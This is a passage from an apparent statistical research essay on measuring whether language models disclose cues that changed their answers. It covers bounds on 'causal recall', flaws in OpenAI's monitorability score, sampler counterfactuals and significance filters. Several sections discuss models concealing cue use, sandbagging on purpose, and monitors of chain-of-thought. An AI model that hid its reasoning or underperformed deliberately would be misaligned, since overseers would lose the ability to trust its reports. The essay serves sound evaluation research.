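| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 28% to 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0% to 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 40% to 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 80% to 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0% to 100% |

The range is narrow when the model rarely gives the hinted answer on its own. If neither limit reaches 0 or 1, the range's width is p0/(p1 − p0), which is 20 percentage points in the second row. Running the same item more often makes the estimates of the two limits more precise but doesn't reduce this width. The estimates can still be imprecise. Fu and colleagues sample eight rollouts per arm, which would give the running example's total effect of 30 percentage points a standard error of about 24 points. An evaluator who wants a narrower range has to choose questions and cues that bring p0 closer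 to zero, as *CRoS* does with open-ended questions and wrong hints.

Guan, Xie and Baker at OpenAI derived equivalent bounds at about the same time and published them on 20 October 2026 in a research note, *Beyond g-mean²*. Fu and colleagues report that they reached the result independently and that their public evaluation code already included the lower bound on 14 October.

### The assumption that a cue never backfires

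Statisticians who use principal strata often assume monotonicity, which in a cue test means that the "only without the cue" stratum is empty, so the cue never pushes the model away from the hinted answer. This is plausible for many cues, but a professor's unexplained opinion might lead a model to check its work more carefully and reject the hinted answer when it would otherwise have given it. An experiment that shows only one potential answer per run can't rule this out. Papazoglou and colleagues likewise say that monotonicity can't be verified in a trial and should be judged case by case.

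The bounds hold without monotonicity, and assuming it doesn't narrow them. Monotonicity determines the number of cue-driven answers, exactly 30 in the running example, but not which answers have the acknowledgments. Fu and colleagues prove that the bounds stay the same by constructing, for any value within them, a set of cases that satisfies monotonicity and reproduces all the observed frequencies. For three possible values in the running example, their construction gives the following numbers per 100 cued runs.

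| Causal recall | Cue-driven, acknowledged | Cue-driven, silent | Either way, acknowledged | Either way, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 40% | 12 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| 80% | 24 | 6 | 0 | 30 |

In every row, the model gives 60 hinted answers and 24 acknowledgments, and it would give the hinted answer in 30 of 100 runs without the cue. Separate cued and uncued runs, however many, therefore could not distinguish a model that discloses none of its cue-driven answers from one that discloses 80% of them.

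Monotonicity leaves the widest range for causal recall, 0% to 80%. Suppose instead that 12 of every 100 runs belong to "only without the cue". Then 42 answers are cue-driven, and the model would have given only 18 of the hinted answers anyway. At least 6 of the 24 acknowledgments must therefore be on cue-driven answers, which puts causal recall between 14% and 57%. But an evaluator would need to know the number 12 to use this narrower range, and can't learn it from separate runs.

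One trial design avoids the problem by making the treatment available only to patients assigned to it. Nobody in the control group takes it, so there are no always-takers or defiers, and everyone who takes the treatment is a complier. The equivalent in a cue test is an item with p0 = 0. Every hinted answer in the cued arm is then cue-driven, and the observed acknowledgment rate is the causal recall.

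### OpenAI's score as an upper bound

In OpenAI's score, minimal-criterion sensitivity is the part that rewards detection. Its formula, min(1, a/R), is the upper bound on causal recall. A monitor gets full credit if it flags at least as many hinted answers as the cue must have caused, even if they aren't the ones the cue caused. The full score, g-mean², multiplies this sensitivity by a penalty for false alarms. The penalty is the square root of the product of two rates: how often the monitor doesn't flag cued runs that end in an answer other than the hinted one, and how often it doesn't flag uncued runs.

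In the running example, suppose the monitor stays silent in 90% of cued runs without the hinted answer and in all uncued runs. The score is then 0.8 × √(0.9 × 1) = 0.76. Fu and colleagues also report scores based on the lower bound. With the same penalty, the running example would score 0 on that version.

A reader who treats minimal-criterion sensitivity as an estimate of causal recall will therefore tend to overestimate how much a model discloses. The problem is worst for weak cues. If a cue raises the rate of hinted answers from 50% to 55%, R is about 0.09, and a model gets perfect sensitivity by acknowledging the cue in one of every eleven hinted answers. All of those acknowledgments could be on answers it would have given anyway. Guan and colleagues exclude items with no positive effect, but on an item with a small positive effect almost any monitor can meet the minimum.

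The sensitivity can also rise without any change in how often the model mentions the cue. With p1 at 0.6 and a at 0.4, raising p0 from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the sensitivity from 48% to 80%, while the lower bound drops from 28% to zero. The sensitivity rises because the cue has to account for fewer of the model's answers. This could easily happen when the cue points to the correct answer, since p0 rises as a model gets better at the questions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* scores models with the same ratio, and all five of its answer-cue tasks use the correct answer as the cue. On such tasks, a more accurate model can get a higher disclosure score partly because it relies less on the cue. Fu and colleagues found that the two bounds moved in opposite directions on one task after training a model to disclose more.

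The penalty for false alarms doesn't cover "either way" answers. It uses only runs with no cue and cued runs that end in some other answer, so acknowledgments on hinted answers in cued runs never count as false alarms. A model that claimed the cue's influence every time it gave the hinted answer in a cued run, and at no other time, would get a perfect score. In the running example, up to half of those claims could be about answers it would have given without the cue.

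### Assumptions that give a single number

An evaluator who wants one number instead of a range has to assume something about how often the model acknowledges the cue in each stratum. The simplest assumption is that it does so equally often in cue-driven and "either way" answers. Causal recall then equals the observed acknowledgment rate, 40% in the running example, for any value of π. Park and colleagues call the equivalent assumption in trials principal ignorability. They regard it as untestable because researchers can only partly observe who belongs to which stratum, and as doubtful when an unmeasured factor affects both uptake and outcomes. For example, two patients with the same recorded health history may face different obstacles to getting care, which affect both whether they enrol in insurance and their later health.

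All the rollouts of an item share the same prompt, but their chains of thought can differ. In one rollout the model may reach "Hohokam" from the archaeology and mention the professor in passing. In another it may lean towards "Mississippian" and then defer to the professor. A candid model would be more likely to acknowledge the professor's influence in the second rollout, where its answer is also more likely to be cue-driven. Acknowledgment would then be more common among cue-driven answers, and causal recall would be higher than 40%.

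An evaluator could assume only that acknowledgment is at least as common in cue-driven answers as in the others. The observed rate is an average of the two groups' rates, so causal recall can't then be lower, and the range for the running example becomes 40% to 80%. The assumption seems reasonable for a model that makes no effort to hide anything. It is least safe for the models that developers worry about most, because a model that had learned to conceal forbidden help might credit an answer key when its own work agreed with the key and say nothing when it had copied the answer.

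Park and colleagues' method shows how much depends on the assumption. It uses a factor Λ to limit how far the odds of being a complier can vary with the outcome. If Λ is 1, the outcome carries no information about the stratum. If Λ is 2, the odds for patients with a given outcome can be anywhere from half to double the overall odds. The method assumes monotonicity. In the running example, monotonicity makes the odds that a hinted answer is cue-driven 1 to 1, which would give these ranges:

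| Limit on the odds (Λ) | Cue-driven answers among the 24 acknowledged | Causal recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 40% |
| 2 | 8 to 16 | 27% to 53% |
| 5 | 4 to 20 | 13% to 67% |
| no limit | 0 to 24 | 0% to 80% |

With no limit, the method gives Fu and colleagues' bounds, because the highest possible average for the compliers comes from assigning them the best observed outcomes, and the lowest from assigning them the worst. The data don't determine Λ, so the evaluator must justify the value they choose. The table shows what a reader must assume to accept 40% as roughly right. Even if acknowledgment only doubles or halves the odds that the cue caused the answer, causal recall could be 13 percentage points above or below that figure.

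Dividing a by R gives 80%. This assumes instead that every acknowledgment accompanies a cue-driven answer. It also requires monotonicity, meaning that no runs belong to "only without the cue". If 12 of every 100 runs do, then 24 of 42 cue-driven answers are acknowledged, and causal recall is 57%.

The instrumental variables estimator, the usual method for trials with non-compliance, also gives 80%. As Papazoglou and colleagues explain, it divides the difference in average outcomes between the assigned groups by the difference in the share of people who took the treatment. For a cue test, let the outcome be a hinted answer with an acknowledgment, and let giving the hinted answer count as taking the treatment. The outcome occurs in 24% of cued runs and in no uncued runs, because without a cue there is nothing to acknowledge. The rate of hinted answers differs by 30 percentage points, so the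 estimate is 24/30, or 80%.

In a trial, this estimator gives the average effect among compliers if monotonicity holds and assignment affects the outcome only by changing who takes the treatment (the exclusion restriction). The exclusion restriction is often plausible in a double-blind trial, where patients don't know which treatment they were assigned. It is much less plausible in a cue test, because the model reads the cue in every cued run and can credit it even when its answer stays the same, which violates the restriction.

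The data can sometimes show that these assumptions are wrong. When a is 0.7 in the running example, dividing by R gives 140%, which is impossible because 42 acknowledgments can't all fall on 30 answers. Either the model acknowledged the cue on some answers it would have given anyway, or the cue pushed it away from the hinted answer in some runs. OpenAI's formula caps the result at 100%, so a published score of 100% could mean that the assumptions fit the data or that they failed. Reporting a and R separately would let readers see which.

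### Whether the stratum is worth measuring

Some statisticians doubt that principal strata are useful targets. Pearl asked in 2011 whether principal stratification was a goal or merely a tool, and argued that researchers are seldom interested in a stratum for its own sake. In 2012 Dawid and Didelez objected that a stratum depends on a pair of outcomes that nobody can observe together. A doctor can't tell which patients are compliers, so the doctor can't directly use an effect among compliers to decide whom to treat.

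VanderWeele replied to Pearl in 2011 that the strata had clarified several problems, including non-compliance and outcomes that death can prevent. If some patients die within a year of treatment, researchers can't compare every patient's quality of life at one year, but they can compare it among those who would have survived under either treatment. VanderWeele also accepted that the strata are the wrong tool for mediation, which concerns how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step.

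Causal recall fits the cases that VanderWeele defended. People run cue tests to learn whether a model admits that a cue changed its answer, and that question makes sense only for answers that the cue did change. The stratum therefore comes from the question, not the statistical method. That stratum would be the wrong population for studying how a cue's influence travels through the written reasoning.

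Dawid and Didelez's objection is stronger. A developer can't pick out the cue-driven transcripts to read, retrain on or discard, and causal recall doesn't help with that. The stratum can still help summarise a model, though how well the data identify it depends on the item. When p0 is zero, every hinted answer in the cued arm belongs to the stratum. When p0 is 0.1 and p1 is 0.6, causal recall lies between 28% and 48%, which rules out both full disclosure and none. When p0 is 0.5, the data barely constrain causal recall, and reporting a single number would hide that.

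### Cues that shape the reasoning but not the answer

Like the flip rule, causal recall leaves out cases where a cue influences the reasoning without changing the answer. Fu and colleagues give an example in which a model follows a correct hint 80% of the time and, independently, would find the correct answer without it 25% of the time. In 100 cued runs, the model gives the hinted answer 85 times. It uses the hint in 80 of these runs, but only 60 are cue-driven, because in the other 20 it would have found the answer anyway.

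Suppose that this model acknowledges the hint in the 60 cue-driven runs but doesn't mention it in the other 20. Its causal recall is 100%, even though it leaves out the hint in a quarter of the runs where it used it. Those 20 runs matter as much as the 60 to someone who wants to know whether a student solved a problem or copied the answer. They matter less to someone who wants to know whether hidden advice is changing a model's decisions, because the decisions would have been the same without the hint.

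The objection also affects how to read acknowledgments on "either way" answers. If the model credits the hint in those 20 runs, the acknowledgment is true even though the hint made no difference to the answer. An evaluator who counted these acknowledgments as false alarms would penalise the model for accurate reports. This makes OpenAI's decision to leave them out of the penalty more defensible, although the decision also lets false claims of influence go unpenalised.

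Fu and colleagues apply their theorem only to cue-driven answers, but the argument also covers the wider target, the share of all hint-influenced answers that come with an acknowledgment. The only fact about cue-driven answers that the proof uses is that they make up at least R of the hinted answers in the cued arm. The cue influenced every cue-driven answer, so the influenced answers also make up at least R, and the same bounds follow. For the model that conceals 20 uses of the hint, a and R are both 60/85, which gives a range of 58% to 100%. The model's causal recall of 100% and its disclosure rate of 75% across all uses of the hint both lie within that range, so an evaluator can't tell from the bounds which of the two a published score is closer to.

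## Random sampling and the meaning of "would have answered otherwise"

Defining the four strata requires assuming that each run has a definite answer both with the cue and without it. This assumption is less natural for a rollout than for a patient in a trial, who is one person with one medical history. Suppose the model answers "Hohokam" in 60% of cued rollouts and 30% of uncued ones. What a particular cued rollout would have answered without the cue depends on what else the experimenter holds fixed when removing it.

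### The item or the draw

If only the question stays the same, the unit is the item. Without the cue, an item has a 0.3 probability of getting the hinted answer rather than one fixed answer, so it doesn't belong to any one stratum.

The alternative is to keep the random numbers the same too. A sampler, which is a short piece of code, picks each token using the model's probabilities and freshly generated random numbers. Once those numbers are fixed, the prompt determines the whole rollout. The unit is then the item together with one draw of random numbers, and it has a definite answer in each arm.

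Causal recall needs this second kind of unit. Fu and colleagues model a rollout as a system of equations that takes the cue and some background randomness as inputs, and they assume that the randomness has the same distribution in both arms. They don't specify which uncued draw corresponds to which cued draw. Their bounds on causal recall hold for every possible correspondence, but determining a single value requires specifying one.

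The model's output probabilities don't determine the correspondence. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that these probabilities are enough to predict how often each answer will appear after a change to the model. Working out what a given text would have been after the change also requires knowing exactly how the sampler turns probabilities into tokens.

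### Three ways to link the arms

Suppose the question about the temple-mound builders has three options. The professor's hint points to the Hohokam, a culture of the American Southwest, but it also makes the model more likely to pick the Mogollon, another culture from that region. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the model answers in one token without reasoning.

| Answer | Without the cue | With the cue |
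|---|---|---|
| Mississippian | 50% | 10% |
| Hohokam (hinted) | 30% | 60% |
| Mogollon | 20% | 30% |

The simplest option is to leave the two arms unlinked, so that each draws its own random numbers. The cued answer is then "Hohokam" and the uncued answer something else in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. Researchers get pairs like these when they run the two arms separately. This is an odd account of what the cue changed, because removing the cue also means drawing new random numbers.

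Another method, inverse-CDF sampling, uses one random number per token. The sampler lays the options end to end along a line from 0 to 100, gives each a length equal to its percentage probability, and returns the option the number lands on. Using the same number in both arms links them, but the result depends on the order of the options. Suppose the number is 20. In alphabetical order, "Hohokam" covers 0 to 30 without the cue and 0 to 60 with it, so the answer is "Hohokam" either way. If "Mississippian" comes first, it covers 0 to 50 without the cue but only 0 to 10 with it, and "Hohokam" then covers 10 to 70. The answer is then "Mississippian" without the cue and "Hohokam" with it, so it counts as cue-driven.

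*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives a similar example with four outcomes. Under one ordering, the intervention moves a case to an outcome it had made less likely. No data can rule out this ordering, because every ordering produces the same probabilities. A shared number makes more sense when the outcomes have a natural ranking, which answer options and tokens lack. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) uses one with ranked outcomes, so that a patient never does worse under a better treatment.

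Oberst and Sontag propose a link that doesn't depend on order. For each option, the sampler draws a separate number u between 0 and 1 and converts it to g = −ln(−ln u), which follows a Gumbel distribution. It adds g to the natural logarithm of the option's probability and returns the option with the highest total. Each option then wins exactly as often as its probability requires. To link the arms, the experimenter uses the same Gumbel noise in both, as in this draw:

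| Answer | Noise | Total without the cue | Total with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippian | 0.90 | −0.69 + 0.90 = **0.21** | −2.30 + 0.90 = −1.40 |
| Hohokam | 0.50 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | −0.51 + 0.50 = **−0.01** |
| Mogollon | 0.20 | −1.61 + 0.20 = −1.41 | −1.20 + 0.20 = −1.00 |

"Mississippian" has the highest total without the cue and "Hohokam" has the highest with it, so this draw is cue-driven. The cue can't switch any draw away from "Hohokam" here, because it doubles the probability of "Hohokam", which adds 0.69 to its total in every draw, while "Mogollon" gains only 0.41 and "Mississippian" loses 1.61. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. An answer can change from i to j only if j's probability grew by a larger factor than i's. Stability would still allow some draws to switch away from the hinted answer if the cue had raised a third option's probability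 by a larger factor than the hinted one's.

Over all possible draws, the links give these results per 100 pairs:

| Link between the arms | Hinted either way | Only with the cue | Only without the cue | Same answer in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 18 | 42 | 12 | 29 |
| Shared number, "Mississippian" first | 20 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Shared number, alphabetical order | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
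| Shared Gumbel noise | 30 | 30 | 0 | 58 |

The number of cue-driven answers ranges from 30 to 42, although the model is the same in every row. The cue lowers the probability of "Mississippian" by 40 percentage points, so at most 60 answers in 100 can stay the same. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) gives the general formula for this maximum, and *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that shared Gumbel noise comes close to it. Shared Gumbel noise therefore suits a reader who takes "would have answered otherwise" to mean that removing the cue should change as few answers as possible.

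In every row, answers that appear only with the cue outnumber those that appear only without it by 30, which is the total effect. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that sharing noise changes how outputs pair up, not how often each occurs.

Under the independent link, the model acknowledges the cue as often in cue-driven answers as in other hinted answers, so causal recall in the running example is exactly 40%. A flip-based score on one item therefore measures causal recall, but for a system in which removing the cue also replaces all the random numbers.

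### Replaying a chain of thought

An experimenter who controls the sampler can observe both answers for the same draw. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this to produce alternative versions of student writing. It records the noise, changes the model's input and replays the same noise. If nobody saved the noise behind a text, Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise values that would have produced it. In a cue test, either method would pair each cued rollout with its own uncued version. The experimenter could then count acknowledgments among the cue-driven answers and get one value for causal recall instead of a range.

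Chains of thought are long, so they can diverge even when the noise is replayed. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a short story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure and loses everyone she loves. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and replayed the noise. The next sentence was identical, but the story soon diverged and ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Still, across 4,000 regenerated outputs from two models, replayed noise kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did. With Llama, replayed noise also kept the text closer than a shared inverse-CDF number did.

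A name has little to do with whether a story ends happily, and the same thing could happen in a chain of thought. Stability applies to one token at a time, given the text so far. Once two chains differ, the same noise acts on different probabilities. If the cued chain opens with an extra clause about the professor, every later word also shifts position and is sampled with noise that the uncued chain used for a different word. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that sharing noise makes essentially no difference when two models are very different. The same would probably be true of two long chains that diverge early, so the number of cue-driven answers in the example would move from 30 towards 42, the figure for independent noise.

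The choice of Gumbel noise is partly a convention. It is the default in PyTorch, a software library that many models run on, so for some systems it describes what the sampler does. Many systems also restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues point out that stability is then no longer guaranteed. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that Gumbel noise is the only choice if the sampler adds independent noise from one common distribution to each option's score and picks the highest, but they justify that premise mainly by its long use in research on human decisions. Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, would instead choose whichever mechanism gives the least variable estimates. Low variance is a sensible criterion for an estimator, but it can't establish what a deployed model would have said.

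### Greedy decoding

The choice of link doesn't matter at temperature zero, because the random numbers have no effect. Each item has one answer per arm, so whether the answer flips between arms is a property of the item.

But it describes a different system from the one most people use. Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that models perform worse when they choose tokens deterministically, and providers often recommend a higher temperature. Greedy decoding also turns gradual effects into all-or-nothing ones. Suppose a model answers with a single token and has two options. A cue that raises the probability of the hinted answer from 49% to 51% flips the model's answer, while a cue that raises it from 5% to 45% doesn't. With a chain of thought, the greedy answer may not be the model's most common one when sampling, because choosing the most likely token at each step can lead to a line of reasoning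 that few sampled rollouts follow.

Served models also vary somewhat at temperature zero, as they did in Chua and Evans's experiments. When two tokens are almost tied, tiny rounding differences between runs can change which one the model picks. A single pair of greedy runs is therefore good evidence of a cue's effect only if repeating them gives the same answers.

### Measuring the noise floor

Running the uncued arm twice directly measures how much answers vary by chance. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, did this for three sets of forced choices: which of two groups to save from death, questions from the social-bias test BBQ, and everyday moral dilemmas. They added short cues favouring one option and measured how much the rate of choosing it changed. Then they repeated the uncued runs at the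 same temperature with new random numbers.

| Task | Average shift with a cue | Average drift between uncued runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Everyday dilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

The shifts are 5 to 14 times the drift, so chance can't explain them on average. The cues also had larger effects than irrelevant sentences with similar grammar, which matters because any change to a prompt can change the sampled text.

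These floors are low partly because they describe averages. A condition in the first task pools 100 combinations of group sizes, with eight runs of each. For individual comparisons, the most common of the eight answers differed between the two uncued runs 1.8% of the time on the first task and 4.1% on BBQ. For DeepSeek V3.2 on BBQ, the figure was 7.3%. Answers will flip by chance more often in a test that runs each prompt only once. The re-runs on the first two tasks also left out reasoning models because of the cost. A cue test that scores chains of thought therefore needs floors measured on its own setup.

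### What more samples can settle

Running each item repeatedly gives estimates of p0, p1 and a, which can reveal effects that a search for flips would miss. When Blandfort and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that the user would prefer to save old people, the rate at which it saved the young rose from 57% to 70%. The rate also rose under all ten rewordings of the cue. A flip count would record an occasional switch to saving the old as a success for the cue, even though the cue had the opposite effect overall.

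For the running example, with p0 = 0.3, p1 = 0.6 and a = 0.4, precision improves with the number of runs as follows:

| Runs per arm | Standard error of the total effect | Standard error of a | Cue-driven answers consistent with the true rates, per 60 hinted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 points | 22 points | 30 to 60 |
| 30 | 12 points | 12 points | 30 to 60 |
| 100 | 7 points | 6 points | 30 to 60 |
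| 1,000 | 2 points | 2 points | 30 to 60 |

The last column never changes because separate runs don't measure the joint distribution, meaning how often each uncued answer goes with each cued one. In a two-by-two table with the uncued answer in the rows and the cued answer in the columns, uncued runs give the row totals and cued runs give the column totals. More runs make the totals more exact, but many different sets of cell values add up to the same totals.

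Runs with shared noise do fill in the cells, but only for the sampler that produced them. They can also reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the total effect alone. With independent draws, the difference between one cued and one uncued answer in the example has a variance of 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. If shared noise produces 30 switches towards the hinted answer and none away from it, the variance is 0.30 − 0.30² = 0.21, so fewer than half as many runs give the same precision. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found reductions of up to 75% when comparing similar models. The reduction would shrink as chains of thought diverge, but the estimate of the total effect would stay unbiased.

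### Resampling items

A large number of rollouts can also make a score look more precise than it is. Suppose a study has 50 items, each with 30 cued rollouts that give the hinted answer. The model acknowledges the cue in 80% of rollouts on half the items and never on the other half, for an overall rate of 40%. Treating the 1,500 rollouts as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points and a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points. But another set of 50 items might easily contain 20 or 30 on which the model sometimes acknowledges the cue, instead of 25. Accounting for this variation between items raises the standard error to 5.7 points and widens the interval to about ±11. More rollouts on the same items would barely narrow the interval.

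Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, calculate their intervals by resampling whole scenarios. Each scenario appears with cues for two opposing preferences, several ways of delivering the cue, and three random seeds. They draw scenarios at random with replacement, keep all the transcripts for each, and recompute the score. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When they compare two conditions, they use the same resampled scenarios for both, so that a scenario's difficulty affects both equally.

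The group to resample is the largest one whose members share something. In a test like Young's, six cues share a question and its single uncued answer, so the group to resample is the question rather than the question-cue pair. The method also needs enough groups. Blandfort and colleagues resample demographic factors and report an interval of 12.6 to 17.9 points for the first task, but this interval is rough because the task has only five factors.

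Resampling rollouts within each item is correct if the estimand concerns only those 50 items, in which case the standard error is about 0.7 points. But a claim that one model discloses more than another is nearly always about questions in general.

### Whether the sampler's counterfactuals matter

One position is that the item's probabilities are the only meaningful quantities here. Two companies could serve the same model with samplers that order tokens differently. Users would see identical behaviour, yet 30 of every 60 hinted answers would be cue-driven on one service and 40 of every 60 on the other. A property that changes when nothing observable changes seems to reflect the sampler's code rather than the model's honesty. The story of Captain Maeve adds to the doubt, because if changing a name can alter an ending, a cue can alter an answer by disturbing the text, without its content having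 persuaded the model.

The opposing position is that the sampler is a known mechanism, so its counterfactuals are as real as any other fact about the program. An engineer with the model, the sampler and the saved noise can run the same rollout with and without the cue, whereas nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Suppose a hospital's model recommends a drug after reading a planted note, and an investigator wants to know whether the note changed that recommendation. Replaying the run without the note can show what the system would have recommended on this occasion, while the item's probabilities can show only that such notes often change the recommendation.

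The second position is right about individual cases where the noise is available, and the first is right about comparisons between models. People compare disclosure rates to learn something about how models reason, and they would not learn that from a ranking that could reverse if the token list were reordered. Outside evaluators also rarely know which sampler a provider uses.

A comparison can avoid choosing a sampler by reporting p0, p1 and a for each item, which are the same under every link, or by giving a range that covers every link. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) takes the second approach in another setting, calculating bounds over every mechanism that fits the data and adding monotonicity or stability as constraints where the analyst finds them plausible. Fu and colleagues' bounds give such a range for causal recall. Reporting causal recall as a single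 number requires choosing a link between the arms, and the study should state which one.

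## Significance filters and the items they keep

Studies that score models by a/R, capped at 100%, first drop items on which the cue has little effect. R is close to zero on such items, so a few more hinted answers in either arm can change the score drastically.

Not all the reasons for using significance filters are arithmetic. *OwlSight* (2026), which proposes a monitor for chains of thought, argues that a cue that doesn't change the model's behaviour gives the monitor nothing meaningful to detect. Bürger and colleagues add that a very small effect may come from a cue that only tipped a close decision, and that a chain of thought that omits it may still include every key factor.

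These reasons justify dropping items whose true effect is weak. But researchers know only the estimated effect, so random variation between runs partly determines which items they keep.

### Three filtering rules

Guan and colleagues compare three rules in their April 2026 note. Each rule starts with 30 runs of an item with the cue and 30 without.

The positive-effect rule keeps an item if the estimated effect is above zero. OpenAI used it in its original paper on monitorability, and *OwlSight* still used it in October 2026.

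The significance rule keeps an item only if the estimated effect exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. A cue with no effect passes this test about 2.5% of the time.

The split-sample rule, which OpenAI now uses, applies the same 1.96 threshold to a random 60% of the runs, or 18 per arm. If the item passes, the evaluator calculates its score from the other 12 runs per arm. Those runs must also show a positive effect, because otherwise R would be zero or negative.

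OpenAI also withholds the result of a whole test if fewer than 10% of its items are eligible. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a study of how training affects monitorability, uses a similar threshold of 5%.

Guan and colleagues simulate a test in which the cue has no effect on 90% of items and a large effect on the other 10%. If such a test had 1,000 items, the positive-effect rule would keep about 450 items with no effect and at most 100 with a real effect. The significance rule would keep about 20 of the items with no effect, and the split-sample rule about 10.

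### The winner's curse

The significance rule removes most of the noise items, but it distorts the estimates for the items it keeps. Suppose an item has p0 = 0.30 and p1 = 0.40, so the true effect is 0.10. With 30 runs per arm, the standard error is

√((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)/30) = 0.122,

and the estimated effect has to exceed 1.96 × 0.122 = 0.24. The estimate is roughly normally distributed around 0.10, so it passes only if it comes out at least 1.14 standard errors too high. This happens about 13% of the time. The average estimate among the survivors is

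0.10 + 0.122 × φ(1.14)/(1 − Φ(1.14)) = 0.10 + 0.122 × 1.64 = 0.30,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and 1 − Φ is the area beyond that point. The estimated effect is three times the true one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The filter also inflates R. When an effect is overestimated, usually the estimated cued rate is too high and the estimated uncued rate is too low. Among the items that pass, the estimated cued rate averages about 0.51 instead of 0.40, and the estimated uncued rate about 0.21 instead of 0.30. The estimate of R is therefore about 0.30/0.51 = 0.59 instead of 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The filter doesn't use acknowledgments, so the estimate of a isn't biased. If the model acknowledges the cue in 20% of its hinted answers, the true a/R is 80%, but the scores of the items that pass average about 34%.

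This also undermines the use of a/R as an upper bound on causal recall. Fu and colleagues note that their bounds apply to the true rates and that estimates carry sampling error. Causal recall on this item could be as high as 80%, so a score of 34% from a surviving item isn't an upper bound.

Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that significance filters always exaggerate effects on average. The relative exaggeration depends on the ratio of the true effect to its standard error. It shrinks as the test's power (its chance of detecting the effect) grows, and a stricter threshold increases it. They also prove that when the power is 50% or less, 95% confidence intervals for significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

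The table applies the three rules to items with p0 = 0.3, using the normal approximation. Each cell gives the share of these items that the rule keeps and the average estimated effect among the kept items.

| True effect | Positive-effect rule | Significance rule | Split-sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, estimate 0.09 | 2.5%, estimate 0.28 | 1%, estimate 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 79%, estimate 0.14 | 13%, estimate 0.30 | 6%, estimate 0.20 |
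| 0.30 | 99%, estimate 0.30 | 69%, estimate 0.36 | 45%, estimate 0.32 |

Among items that pass the significance rule, all three kinds have similar estimates, between 0.28 and 0.36. Someone who saw only these items would struggle to tell a cue with no effect from one with an effect of 30 points. Guan and colleagues call them "p-hacked" survivors, after the practice of searching data for significant results.

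### A fall in monitorability that came from noise

OpenAI's sandbagging test measures whether a monitor can detect that a model gave a wrong answer on purpose. In the original paper, the score fell late in a frontier model's reinforcement learning run. One alarming explanation would be that training had taught the model to hide its intentions.

Guan and colleagues now attribute the fall to noise. The average effect among the items in the score was approaching zero at the same time, which suggests the model had largely stopped sandbagging. They also read samples from before and after the fall. In the later ones, many wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. They came from problems where the intervention had little effect, and often they weren't the wrong answer the prompt had hinted at.

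Honest mistakes lower the score because the model has no sandbagging to mention, so the monitor finds none and the item scores zero. If 50 items with a real effect average 80% and 50 noise items score zero, the overall score is 40%, even though the noise items don't change how much the model discloses when it does sandbag.

The 10% reporting threshold should have caught this, but it couldn't under the positive-effect rule. When an intervention has no effect on any item, about half the estimates are still above zero, so the eligible share stays far above 10%. Under the split-sample rule, the share would be about 1%. When Guan and colleagues applied the split-sample rule to the sandbagging run, the eligible share was below the threshold from roughly step 600 onwards, and OpenAI no longer reports a score for those steps.

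The shrinking effect and the reading of samples are good evidence for this explanation, and neither depends on the new filter. But after step 600 the model sandbagged too rarely for the test to measure whether it would have disclosed the sandbagging, so the missing score doesn't show that monitorability held steady.

### What splitting the samples repairs

Splitting works because one set of runs determines whether an item is eligible and a separate set produces its score. A lucky result in the first 18 runs per arm does not affect the other 12. If the evaluator scored every item that passed, the average estimated effect in the second part would equal the true effect.

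However, the rule also drops passing items that show no positive effect in the second part, which is another selection on a noisy estimate. For the item with a true effect of 0.10, about 30% of second-part estimates fall below zero. Removing them raises the average of the rest to about 0.20, which is better than 0.30 but still twice the true effect because of the winner's curse.

Dividing by an estimated effect causes another bias, because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. On the same item, acknowledged hinted answers make up 8% of cued runs, so the true score is 0.08/0.10 = 80%. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half, which is correct on average. The scores are then 160% and 53%, which average 107%. Capping scores at 100% brings the average down to 77%, because the cap lowers the overestimate but doesn't change the underestimate.

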